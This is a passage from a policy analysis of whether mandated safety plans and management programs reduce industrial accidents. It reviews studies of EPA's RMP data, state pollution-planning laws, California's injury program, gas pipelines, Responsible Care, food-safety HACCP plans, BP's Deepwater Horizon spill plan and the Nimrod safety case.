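### What EPA could not measure

In 2013 the consultancy Industrial Economics examined whether EPA had enough data to measure the effect of its inspections at RMP facilities. Its report for the agency, *OSWER Risk Management Program Evaluation Scoping Project*, concluded that the existing data would not support an evaluation.

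The consultants saw that accident counts alone could not show whether inspections worked, since many uninspected facilities never have an accident either. They called this a general problem for prevention programs, in which success means "something not happening". They therefore wanted evidence on whether firms changed what they did after an inspection, for instance by updating their procedures or cutting their stocks, but EPA had very little.

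| To find out | EPA had |
|---|---|
| What firms changed | Filed plans that mostly gave dates of changes without describing them |
| Whether changes followed an inspection | Very few facilities with a second inspection; at about 5% of facilities a year, a first visit to all of them would take 20 years |
| What inspectors found | Paper reports in regional offices, uneven in format and quality |
| Whether inspected facilities had fewer accidents | Inspection records from 2007 onwards, and a table linking them to accident histories for about 80% of facilities |
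| Whether it helped to focus on "high-risk" facilities | A policy only a few years old, which each region applied differently |

The consultants thought the only one of these questions EPA could study quantitatively was whether inspected facilities had fewer accidents, and even then it could show a correlation but not a cause. An inspection may also make a firm more likely to report its next accident, so inspected facilities could look more dangerous than uninspected ones. Case studies could help answer some of the other questions, but EPA would need approval from the White House budget office to ask more than nine firms the same questions.

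EPA could have closed some of the gaps at little cost. Its consultants suggested adding a menu to the filing form where firms would record what they had changed, and finishing the table that linked the databases. They also proposed a pilot study in which EPA would inspect a small but statistically sound sample of facilities more often, and they expected useful results within one to two years. Thirteen years later, in its 2026 proposal, EPA was still asking the public how to collect better data on what some of its requirements achieve.

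## What do studies with comparison groups find?

The RMP rule lacks a comparison group, but some other mandates cover only part of an industry, so researchers can compare the part that is covered with the part that isn't. In the 1990s, only 14 states adopted laws requiring factories to plan how to cut toxic pollution. A federal rule requires gas companies to run a safety program for pipelines in populated areas but not for those in open country. The American Chemistry Council requires its member firms to run a safety program, while other chemical firms only have to follow the law.

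These studies measure different outcomes. The research on state planning laws measures emissions, and an evaluation of California's workplace safety rule counts mostly everyday injuries. Only the research on pipelines and on the chemical industry's scheme counts accidents, and its results are the hardest to interpret.

### How the comparison works

Several of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose two states, North and South, each have 1,000 factories, and North starts to require safety plans. In the five years before the law, North's factories have 60 accidents and South's have 50. In the five years after it, both have 45. Difference-in-differences subtracts South's change from North's, which gives (45 − 60) − (45 − 50) = −10. If North's accidents would have fallen by five without the law, as South's did, the law prevented 10 of the 55 accidents North would otherwise have had,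 or 18%. Looking only at North's change would give an estimate of 15 accidents prevented, and comparing the states only after the law would give an estimate of zero.

The method assumes that without the law both states would have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if North passed its law after an unusually bad few years, because its count would probably have fallen anyway. The four totals are also still so small that chance alone would typically move the result by about 14 accidents in either direction, more than the estimated effect.

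### Pollution fell where states required plans

Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, tested the 14 state laws with data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report the toxic chemicals they release. The laws required each plant to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Some, like the Massachusetts law, did not require firms to carry out their plans.

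Plants subject to the planning laws cut their total releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means using or creating less of a toxic substance instead of cleaning it up afterwards. Coglianese and Nash, who describe an early version of this research, report an extra cut of nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar facilities not covered by the laws.

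This is the best evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do. The sample is large, the government imposed the rule, and plants elsewhere provide a comparison. But lower releases don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. A paint factory can reduce the solvent that evaporates from its vats every day without making an explosion any less likely. If it cuts releases by storing less solvent, it probably reduces the explosion risk too, but data on pounds released can't distinguish the two cases.

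The plants also report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper on pollution prevention plans, notes that regulators' ability to monitor pollution could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A planning law may therefore change how carefully a plant measures its releases as well as how much it releases. The states that passed these laws may also have differed from other states, for instance in how hard local campaigners were already pressing factories to clean up.

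The average effect over a law's first years may also not hold in later years. A factory looking for savings for the first time will probably find the cheap ones, such as fixing a leaking seal or replacing a solvent with water. By the third renewal of its plan, it may find few more without a large investment. Early gains could therefore make any rule that relies on periodic renewal look more effective over the whole cycle than it is.

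The size of the gain also depends on what a plant does after planning. EPA analysed more than 30 years of data from the same register, updating research first published in 2015 as *The Impact of Pollution Prevention*. It estimates that the average source reduction project cuts releases by 9% to 16% in the year the plant carries it out. The effect varies a good deal with the type of project:

| Type of project | Fall in releases |
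|---|---|
| Replacing or modifying materials | 20% |
| Changing the product | 12% |
| Changing the process or equipment | 8% |
| Better operating practices and training | 5% |
| Better management of stocks and materials | 4% |

Training and operating procedures make up much of a typical safety program, but they reduced emissions only about a quarter as much as changing the material did. Training may matter more for preventing accidents, where an operator's reaction within a few minutes can decide the outcome. Still, a regulator can't assume that two plants with equally thorough plans have benefited equally from them.

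Coglianese and Nash also describe two studies of requirements and programs outside state planning laws. In one, Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities, some of which had adopted a formal environmental management system because a customer insisted on it. Managers at these facilities reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than managers at facilities without a system, but the two groups did not differ significantly on other measures. Spills and leaks are the closest outcome to accidents in the pollution research. But the managers rated their own performance, and someone who has just installed a system has a reason to believe that it works.

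Jason Scott Johnston studied a voluntary EPA program for metal finishers, which began in 1998 and attracted around 300 firms. The firms had made large improvements since 1992, the program's baseline year, but Johnston found that many of these came before the program existed. He concluded that the program's effect was limited at best.

### Everyday injuries fell where inspectors looked past the document

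Since July 1991, California has required every employer to run an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. The employer must put someone in charge, look for hazards and correct them, investigate injuries, train workers, and put the program in writing. State inspectors check the program on almost every visit, but they visit only 8,000 to 10,000 of the state's more than 700,000 workplaces a year.

Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011) looked for an effect in several ways in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a draft for the research organisation RAND, which later published it as a technical report. They first compared workplace death rates in California with those in other states and found no relative improvement in California after the rule took effect. From 1992 onwards, California's rate fell by less than the rate in the rest of the country. The researchers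 put little weight on this comparison because many other things affect a whole state's safety record.

OSHA, which wanted a similar national rule, expected much larger reductions. According to *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014), the agency claimed that injuries fall by 15% to 35% at employers that adopt such programs, and estimated that universal adoption would cut the national injury rate by 12.4%. A fall of that size in California's deaths would have been hard to miss, though a program could reduce injuries more than deaths.

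Mendeloff and colleagues then studied the workplaces that inspectors had visited, since only those had compliance records. They left out agriculture and construction, two of the most dangerous sectors, because the data were poor. About a quarter of inspections found a violation of the rule. In about two-thirds of these cases, the inspector cited only the general requirement to have a program, which usually meant that the employer had no written document. In other cases, the inspector cited a specific failure, such as not training workers or not investigating injuries.

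Employers without the document had better safety records than employers with no violation, while employers cited only for specific failures had worse ones. An inspector who asked to see the document and then left would therefore have learned little about how dangerous the workplace was. Senior officials at the state agency told the researchers that its inspectors often did this.

The test that comes closest to measuring cause and effect compares changes in injury rates at cited workplaces with changes at other inspected workplaces. It found no effect after citations for a missing document. After citations for specific failures, injury rates fell by 22% in the following year, excluding inspections triggered by an accident. Across all inspections, the average fall was 26%, or about one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees. After citations for poor training, injury rates fell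 by 44%.

These numbers come from data that OSHA collected mainly from manufacturing sites with at least 40 employees. A second dataset, based on injury reports to the state's workers' compensation system, showed no effect. Employers faced no penalty for failing to file those reports, which left large gaps in the data, so a real improvement might not have shown up in them.

The 44% figure needs particular caution. Workplaces cited for poor training had worse injury records beforehand and better ones afterwards. The citations could have produced this pattern, but so could chance, because a workplace that has an unlucky year will usually have fewer injuries the next year, whatever an inspector does. The researchers reduced this risk by leaving out the year of the inspection and analysing accident investigations separately, but they could not remove it.

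Even if the effect is real, it comes from the combination of a rule, an inspector who found a specific failure, and an employer who then had to fix it. Inspectors cited specific failures in only 5% of inspections, or 400 to 500 workplaces a year out of more than 700,000. If the rule had no effect anywhere else, a 26% drop at those workplaces would not show up in any statewide total. Mendeloff and colleagues think that the safety effects in California "have probably been real but not very large". Those effects are mostly on falls, cuts and strains, and Elliott and colleagues found no significant link between such injuries and chemical accidents.

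### Pipelines with a safety program still had more incidents

Pipeline regulation offers a more direct test because a federal rule requires safety programs for some pipes but not others, and companies must report serious incidents on both. Since 2004, gas companies have had to run an "integrity management" program for large transmission pipelines in populated areas. The company calculates how far the heat would reach if the pipe ruptured and caught fire, and identifies the stretches where many people would be in range. For those stretches, it lists what might make the pipe fail, tests the pipe, repairs the defects it finds and later retests it. The rule requires action as well as a plan, and federal or state inspectors check the programs.

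The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed the results after ten years in *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015). Since 2009, it had investigated three serious accidents that together killed eight people and destroyed 41 homes, and it had concerns about the company's program in each case. The table gives the NTSB's counts for 2010 to 2013 and rates for each group of causes, calculated from its mileage figures.

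| 2010–2013 | Pipe that needs a program | Other pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 20,000 miles | About 279,000 miles |
| All reported incidents | 42 | 333 |
| Per 1,000 miles a year | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Caused by corrosion or material failure | 5 | 95 |
| Per 1,000 miles a year | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| All other causes | 37 | 238 |
| Per 1,000 miles a year | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The NTSB concluded that the rule had kept corrosion and material failures low, but found "no evidence" of an overall decline in incidents on the pipes it covers. The required tests are good at finding rust and bad welds, but they can't detect a valve that is about to stick or prevent a builder from hitting the pipe while digging. Equipment failure and excavation caused almost half of the incidents on covered pipe. The rule required companies to consider every threat, but it required specific tests for only some of them.

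Whether the rule reduced even corrosion and material failures depends on how often covered pipe would have failed without it. Covered pipe had five such incidents. At the same rate as other pipe, it would have had about seven, and chance would produce a count of five or fewer about a third of the time. But populated areas also have more than twice the rate of incidents from other causes. If corrosion and material failures were naturally twice as common there too, covered pipe would have had about 15, and a count as low as five would be very unlikely without the rule.

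The truth probably lies between the two. People dig near pipes more often in towns, which has nothing to do with rust. But companies must report incidents above a certain level of damage, and a leak of the same size does more damage near houses. That would raise the count for every cause and make the rule look worse than it is.

A difference-in-differences study would compare the change on covered pipe with the change on other pipe. NTSB could not do this with incident rates, because the regulator only began to publish the length of pipe in populated areas in 2010, six years after the rule took effect. For all gas transmission pipelines, the rate of significant incidents averaged 0.13 per 1,000 miles a year in the ten years before the rule and 0.19 in the ten years after it. This trend is weak evidence for or against the rule, because most of the rise came before it took effect and the rule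 required a program for only about 7% of the pipe.

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a National Academies committee report from the Transportation Research Board, says such rules are hard to judge because catastrophes are rare. In the pipeline case, though, part of the difficulty was that collection of a simple figure began too late.

### The chemical industry's own safety scheme

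The best comparisons of accident counts at chemical plants concern a private scheme called Responsible Care. The American Chemistry Council launched it in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster. As a condition of membership, companies had to follow six codes of management practice, covering pollution as well as safety. Nobody from outside the industry checked that they did, and the council never expelled a member for failing to comply. When a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions about their policies, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine.

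Firms chose whether to join the council, so a simple comparison of members and non-members would be misleading. Members tend to be bigger, and more can go wrong at a large plant. Firms may also join because they already take safety seriously and can easily meet the codes, or because they want to improve a poor reputation.

In a 2013 study in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran tried to get round this problem for 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for something that pushed firms to join the scheme but had no effect of its own on accidents. They chose pressure from pollution regulators, which gives a firm more reason to want the scheme's good name. If plants owned by firms under such pressure have fewer accidents, the researchers can credit the scheme, as long as the pressure did not reduce accidents in some other way. That condition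 may not hold, because replacing old equipment to satisfy a pollution regulator may also make a plant safer.

By this method, membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. For accidents that involved process safety or a breach of the scheme's codes, the reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, or 86%. These figures are inconsistent, because they imply that without the scheme there would have been about 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants but 6.7 of the narrower kind alone. That suggests the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. When the researchers instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Both methods point to fewer accidents, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

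In 2005 the council began requiring members to obtain certification from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a conference paper by Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), tests whether this reduced accidents. It applies difference-in-differences to 21,741 yearly observations of 1,460 chemical facilities between 1995 and 2010, of which 445 belonged to member firms. It counts accidents in OSHA's records that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital. The model controls for fixed differences between facilities, changes in risk common to all facilities in a given year, and past OSHA inspections and fines.

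In the raw counts, member facilities had 3.2 accidents a year before certification and 3.8 after it, while the count at other facilities rose from 5.9 to 6.0. With the adjustments, certification was associated with 0.09 more accidents per 100 facilities a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues tried two other methods to account for firms having chosen to join, and again found no clear effect.

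The researchers suggest that certification brought no extra pressure because safety was already in every firm's interest. Their data can't really establish that, because there were only 150 accidents in 16 years, 55 of them at member facilities. The margin of error around the estimate runs from about 0.44 fewer accidents per 100 facilities to about 0.62 more, and member facilities averaged only 0.81. The result is therefore consistent with certification having cut accidents by about half or raised them by about three-quarters. The researchers also had to assume which firms were members from 2002 to 2004, because the council refused to supply its records.

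One study concerns joining the scheme and the other concerns an outside check on firms already in it, so both can be right. But Li and colleagues also tested the effect of joining for 1995 to 2010, using a model like the one in the earlier study, and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the scheme may have helped mainly in its early years and among the first firms to join, or that the rest of the industry may have caught up.

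The second explanation matters for government mandates. In 1988 neither the PSM standard nor the RMP rule existed, so a plant outside the scheme had no general federal duty to run a process safety program. By the time certification began, many of the "untreated" plants were running programs because the law required it, so both groups in the comparison had plans. The results suggest that the gap between members and non-members closed. This would have happened if the law had brought non-members up to the members' standard, but also if the scheme had become less effective, and the studies don't show which happened.

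According to Li and colleagues, a study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that joining the scheme worsened plants' environmental performance in its early years, when it also appeared to prevent accidents. Another study found that certification reduced members' emissions but had no detectable effect on their accidents. Emissions and accidents did not rise and fall together within this one scheme, so Bennear's pollution results are not evidence of how planning laws affect explosions.

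The table compares the main results. Except for Bennear's study and the test of certification, each concerns a duty to act as well as to plan. The accident studies cover either a private scheme or a rule for which nobody has a proper figure from before it took effect.

| Study | What it counts | Duty | Who checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennear, 14 states | **Emissions:** toxic chemicals released | To plan; some laws did not require firms to follow the plan | Plants reported their own releases | Releases fell by more than in other states |
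| Mendeloff and colleagues, California and other states | **Deaths at work,** from any cause | To plan and act | State inspectors, at just over 1% of workplaces a year | No improvement relative to other states |
| Mendeloff and colleagues, inspected workplaces | **Everyday injuries** | To plan and act | Inspectors who had found a specific failure | Injuries fell by 22% to 26% in one set of data and did not change in another |
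| NTSB, gas pipelines | **Accidents:** reported pipeline incidents | To plan, test and repair | Federal and state inspectors | More incidents per mile on covered pipe, but few from corrosion or material failure |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, joining Responsible Care | **Accidents** at chemical plants | To plan and act, as a condition of membership | At first nobody; other firms in the industry from 1996 | Between 0.66 and 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
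| Li and colleagues, certification under Responsible Care | **Accidents** that killed a worker or put three in hospital | To have an existing program certified | Independent auditors, every three years | No detectable change, though the data could not rule out a halving |

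## When does a plan become paperwork?

As the California inspections suggested, a workplace with the required document isn't necessarily safer than one without it. Paper compliance means meeting a rule's paperwork requirements without reducing the hazard. It can come from laziness or bad faith, but a firm trying to limit its costs may also have good reason to write the document and do nothing more.

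### What a firm gains by looking for hazards

Coglianese and Lazer modelled this as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan. Once it has a plan, it decides whether to carry it out. Four quantities matter:

- Cp is the cost of planning, which the firm knows in advance.
- M is the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan, meaning what it saves minus what it spends. The firm learns M only by planning, so at the start it has to go by the expected value, E(M).
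- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
- P2 is the expected penalty for planning and then not carrying out the plan.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a 5% chance of a $1 million fine counts as $50,000. A firm that doesn't plan gets −P1. A firm that plans and follows through gets M − Cp, and one that plans but shelves the plan gets −Cp − P2. A firm that already has a plan will therefore carry it out only if doing so costs less than P2.

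Whether the government has to enforce anything depends on whether planning looks worthwhile in advance and whether following through turns out to pay.

| Is planning worth its cost to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Firms that join the European Union's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| No | Yes | Planning | Massachusetts' law on toxic chemicals |
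| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan | Firms that look for savings and find pollution cuts that cost more than they save |
| No | No | Both | Food safety |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. Chemical accidents often fit it too, because a firm doesn't bear all the harm it causes. For example, a $2 million shut-off system might remove a 1% chance of an explosion that would cost the firm $100 million and its neighbours $200 million. The system is worth $3 million to the firm and its neighbours combined, but only $1 million to the firm. M is therefore minus $1 million, and the firm won't install the system unless it expects a penalty of more than $1 million for not doing so.

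Enforcement can also make a firm less willing to look for problems. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million, and otherwise expects to find nothing. Its expected gain before the cost of planning, E(M), is $100,000. If planning costs $50,000, the firm will do it without any law. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(M) falls to −$100,000. After the cost of planning, the firm expects to lose $150,000, so it will plan only if the expected penalty for not planning, P1, is higher than that. With a 5% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $3 million.

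The firm can save money by writing a plan that leaves out the expensive hazard. Suppose it has already found the $2 million problem. Reporting it costs $2 million, while hiding it has an expected cost equal to the penalty for hiding times the chance that an inspector notices. If that chance is 5%, reporting is cheaper only when the penalty exceeds $40 million. The firm is safer still if it doesn't look very hard for hazards, because then it has nothing to hide and there is no record that anyone knew.

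Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only the firm can find are often the ones it can most easily conceal. They conclude that the regulator needs access to the data behind the plan, staff who can judge whether the plan fits the data, and a way to check what the firm does afterwards.

### Food safety plans, three years on

American food regulators tried this approach on thousands of companies in the late 1990s, under a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A company that cooks shrimp, for example, would identify the bacterium listeria as a hazard and the cooker as the place to control it. The company would then set a minimum cooking time and temperature, check that each batch meets them, keep records and decide in advance what to do with a batch that falls short. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced the system for seafood in 1997, and the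 Department of Agriculture (USDA) phased it in for meat and poultry around the same time.

*Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed the seafood rules. FDA visited each plant once a year and usually chose one or two products to examine. In the three districts that produced the most seafood, the plant was not processing the chosen product during the visit about 48% of the time, so the inspector could only read the documents. FDA's manual recommended going back to watch the product being made, but inspectors generally didn't. District officials said they lacked the staff.

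Even as documents, most of the plans were poor. These are FDA's figures for 1999:

| Products FDA inspected | Number |
|---|---|
| All products | 3,525 |
| No plan required, because the inspector saw no likely hazard | 1,055 |
| Plan required | 2,470 |
| … but the firm had none | 542 |
| … and the plan had serious deficiencies | 1,080 |
| … and the plan had no serious deficiencies | 848 |

FDA reported that 44% of firms' plans contained every required component, up from 31% a year earlier. That matches 848 of the 1,928 products that had a plan, but those 848 are only 34% of all the products that needed one. FDA said its grading was strict because a firm had to get all five main components right to pass. An industry association made a similar argument in Just Food's *USA seafood industry has excellent food safety record*, adding that small companies in particular struggled with complex requirements.

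The types of failure partly support the industry's position. If firms were mainly hiding expensive hazards, the most common fault should have been a missing hazard. In GAO's sample of plans from the three districts, about 16% failed to identify hazards properly, while 23% set inadequate limits and 31% had inadequate monitoring records. That looks more like small firms doing the paperwork badly than hiding hazards. But inspectors can't count hazards that firms have hidden well, and some faults that looked clerical were dangerous. For example, 40% of the plans for cooked, ready-to-eat products lacked adequate cooking times and temperatures, which could let listeria survive.

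The penalties were weak too. FDA's main sanction before going to court was a warning letter. Under its own procedures, the agency should have approved these letters within 15 working days, but in 2000 approval took an average of 73 days. P1 and P2 were therefore small for most firms, especially those that no inspector had seen at work.

Some plans left out hazards on the regulator's advice. FDA's guide did not list methylmercury, a toxic substance that builds up in large fish, as a likely hazard, and FDA advised companies not to identify it as one. Yet 9 of 18 samples of imported shark and swordfish in 1998 and 1999 had reached or passed the level at which the agency may act. FDA's reason was that most commercial species contain very little methylmercury and people rarely eat the ones that contain the most. That may be right, but a company could follow FDA's guidance fully and still leave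 methylmercury out of its plan for swordfish.

Meat and poultry plants were a better test of whether more inspection solves the problem, because USDA has inspectors in every plant it regulates. Coglianese and Lazer report that USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them the hazard analysis was incomplete. The resident inspectors could see whether workers followed the plan, but generally lacked the training to judge whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take them up to five more years to review every plan.

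Even so, USDA found 10% to 60% less *Salmonella* than before the new system, depending on the product, and illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These figures have no comparison group, and USDA had also set limits for *Salmonella* and tested the meat against them, which gave companies a reason to clean up however good or bad their plans were. FDA had no equivalent measure for seafood, though it said in its own evaluation that the new system had "already increased the margin of safety".

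### BP's spill plan met the official standard

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for almost three months. BP had a 582-page plan for dealing with a spill anywhere in the Gulf and a 52-page plan for that rig. (A response plan can only limit the damage from an accident.)

The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reported an Associated Press analysis of both plans. The regional plan, written in 2009, named as a wildlife expert a professor who had died in 2005. Its list of vulnerable local animals included walruses, sea otters and seals, none of which live near the Gulf. Several phone numbers were wrong. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) said in its release *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* that the federal government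 had approved the plan even though it contained nothing on how to handle a deepwater blowout.

The mention of walruses did no harm, but it suggests that nobody at BP or in the government had read the plan carefully. A bigger problem was in a part of the plan where BP had followed all the rules. Federal standards required a company to line up enough equipment to recover a given amount of oil each day. The *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report*, from a review for the Coast Guard, found that the equipment on the scene exceeded the plan's requirements. Skimmers, which lift oil off the water, still recovered only 3% or 4% of the oil.

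The fault was in how the government measured capacity. It counted 20% of the rate at which a skimmer could pump, so a skimmer able to pump 10,000 barrels a day counted as 2,000. But oil on the open sea spreads into thin patches, and a skimmer that encounters only 300 barrels a day can recover no more than that. The reviewers wanted a standard based on how much oil the equipment would encounter. They also noted that the existing standard gave companies little reason to buy better skimmers.

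BP's plan failed at the first two of the four steps in the waterworks example. BP had not planned for the kind of accident that happened, and the equipment it had arranged was poorly suited to oil scattered over open water. The regulator deserves most of the blame for the second failure, since a more conscientious company could have followed the same formula and had the same result.

The government's own plans were no better. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, Congress set up committees of officials to write a spill plan for each stretch of coast. The New Orleans committee was supposed to meet every year but met seven times in ten years. Its attendance records show no local government representatives, and its minutes contain no mention of a schedule for testing whether crews could deploy the equipment. Some plans for the Gulf did not identify the wildlife habitats most in need of protection.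 The reviewers believed better planning could have greatly reduced the damage to those places, but they had no way to test this.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct that the manufacturer had fitted around 1969, and later modifications had increased the danger. The government asked a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

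From 2002, military regulations required a safety case for aircraft such as the Nimrod, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was acceptably safe to fly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team prepared the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

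Haddon-Cave traced what happened to one entry in it, Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct. BAE Systems listed the hazard but did not assess it properly. The company left 40% of the hazards "Open", including H73, and 30% "Unclassified". At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. That November a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The Ministry team then worked through the remaining hazards and labelled H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

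Somebody had noticed the hazard, at least on paper, but the process failed at the second step between plan and prevention, when nobody chose a measure to deal with it. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper work on the safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. This is plausible, since the fatal hazard was already on the list. But he also described years of reorganisation and a target to cut costs by 20% in five years, so a better document might not have led to a repair.

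Part of this fits Coglianese and Lazer's model. BAE Systems hid unfinished work from a customer that was unlikely to check, and the adviser did not read the reports, so the expected penalty was close to zero. The model is less helpful in explaining what Haddon-Cave called a "general malaise", the assumption that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway". In the model, a firm weighs the odds that its analysis will find a problem. People who are sure there is no problem will put those odds at zero, and their analysis can be worthless even if they are honest.

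*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a later speech to nuclear engineers, lists twelve faults that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases generally. Many of the safety cases were too long, and some of the bulk was there to justify the consultants' invoices. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Outside consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote documents for people who flew and repaired it every day. At the Nimrod's home base, none of the crews or engineers had taken part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

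He thought such documents had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. This criticism goes beyond wasted money. A bad safety case leaves the crew worse off than having none if their commander would have been more careful with an aircraft that nobody had declared safe.

### Hazard analyses at two refineries

The Chemical Safety Board has investigated accidents at refineries that had the required process hazard analysis and where the danger was known in principle.

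In April 2010 a heat exchanger burst at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and killed seven workers. Hot hydrogen had weakened the steel over many years, a form of damage the industry knew well. The refinery's hazard analyses had listed safeguards against it since 1996. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the listed safeguards were general statements based on judgement, and that nobody had evaluated whether they worked. The refinery could have corrected this each time it renewed the analysis.

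Two years later a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Nineteen workers escaped from a cloud of flammable vapour, and about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment after the fire. Company specialists had recommended more inspections or a better pipe material at least six times in the previous ten years, but the board found that the company had not acted on them effectively. Chevron had noticed the hazard and chosen a remedy but failed at the third step, installing it.

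### Who is the plan for?

In his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents". He studied plans for tasks that organisations had little or no experience of, such as evacuating the area around a nuclear power station, cleaning up a huge oil spill at sea, or recovering from a nuclear war. He argued that these plans serve mainly to persuade the public and regulators that experts have the danger under control. The BP plan, written ten years later, is a good example. Clarke's argument fits rare disasters better than routine work, where staff know the hazards from experience, as waterworks staff know how their connectors corrode.

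Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, extend the idea to everyday activity. They distinguish "safety work", such as audits, meetings, training records and risk assessments, from the "safety of work", meaning that people don't get hurt. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. It may make the workplace safer, but organisations often do it for other reasons, which a regulator also needs to understand. For example, a safety manager may fill in a risk assessment to reassure a client or protect the firm against a lawsuit, and achieve that without changing anything on the shop floor.

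The paper does not test this argument against accident figures, but fieldwork gives it some support. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed how safety staff spent their time and found that it went mostly on administration, demonstrating safety to others and working relationships. Staff found it hard within their organisations to work on physical hazards, and they often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' goals, the managers' goals took priority. The study cannot show how many people would have been hurt without the safety staff's work.

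In a session for Australian inspectors and safety staff, published as Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, the two researchers asked what evidence regulators rely on when they regulate management systems to try to change frontline work. The studies with comparison groups provide only a little evidence that this approach works.

### What writing a plan can teach

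The best reply to the sceptics is that a firm can learn something by writing a plan, even if nobody reads it. Searching for hazards takes time and money, and a firm may not bother if it expects to find little. Coglianese and Lazer note that a planning mandate makes the firm search anyway, and it may then find changes that benefit both itself and the public. Massachusetts' planning-only law is based on this theory, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. These are self-reports, and some facilities may have done the same projects without the law.

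Who learns from a plan depends on who writes it. If a consultant writes it, the consultant learns about the plant and then leaves. Railway companies faced similar criticism after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. Haddon-Cave quotes evidence from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the crash, in which a senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to produce safety cases "completely ineffective", and senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their own employees' contributions were.

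This is why Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases despite what he had found. He called them "invaluable" when properly used and recommended that the armed forces write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases", because a team that sets out to prove an aircraft is safe will tend to conclude that it is. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on aircraft safety cases, now includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on lessons from the Nimrod.

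### Do better plans mean fewer accidents?

The failures at BP, the RAF and the refineries came to light because something went wrong. Investigators rarely read the plans of organisations that have had no disaster, so we can't tell from these cases how common empty plans are or how much they raise the risk. Only BP had the blowout in the Gulf, but the same small Texas contractor had written the spill plans of all five oil companies examined at a 2010 congressional hearing. Oil Change International, a campaign group, quotes the Washington Post's account that four of the plans mentioned walruses and three listed the dead professor.

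A proper test would grade many plans and check whether the firms with better ones had fewer accidents. EPA can't do this for chemical plants from its own files because they don't include the hazard analyses. The closest evidence is Mendeloff and colleagues' work on citations in California, which covers whether a document exists and whether the firm does what it should, but not whether a thorough analysis prevents more accidents than a superficial one.

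American food regulators came close to having the data to compare plan quality with contamination. FDA had graded almost 2,000 seafood plans but had no contamination measurements. USDA had *Salmonella* results for meat but had reviewed only 47 plants in depth, and 44 of those had failed.

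## Do inspections and audits make the difference?

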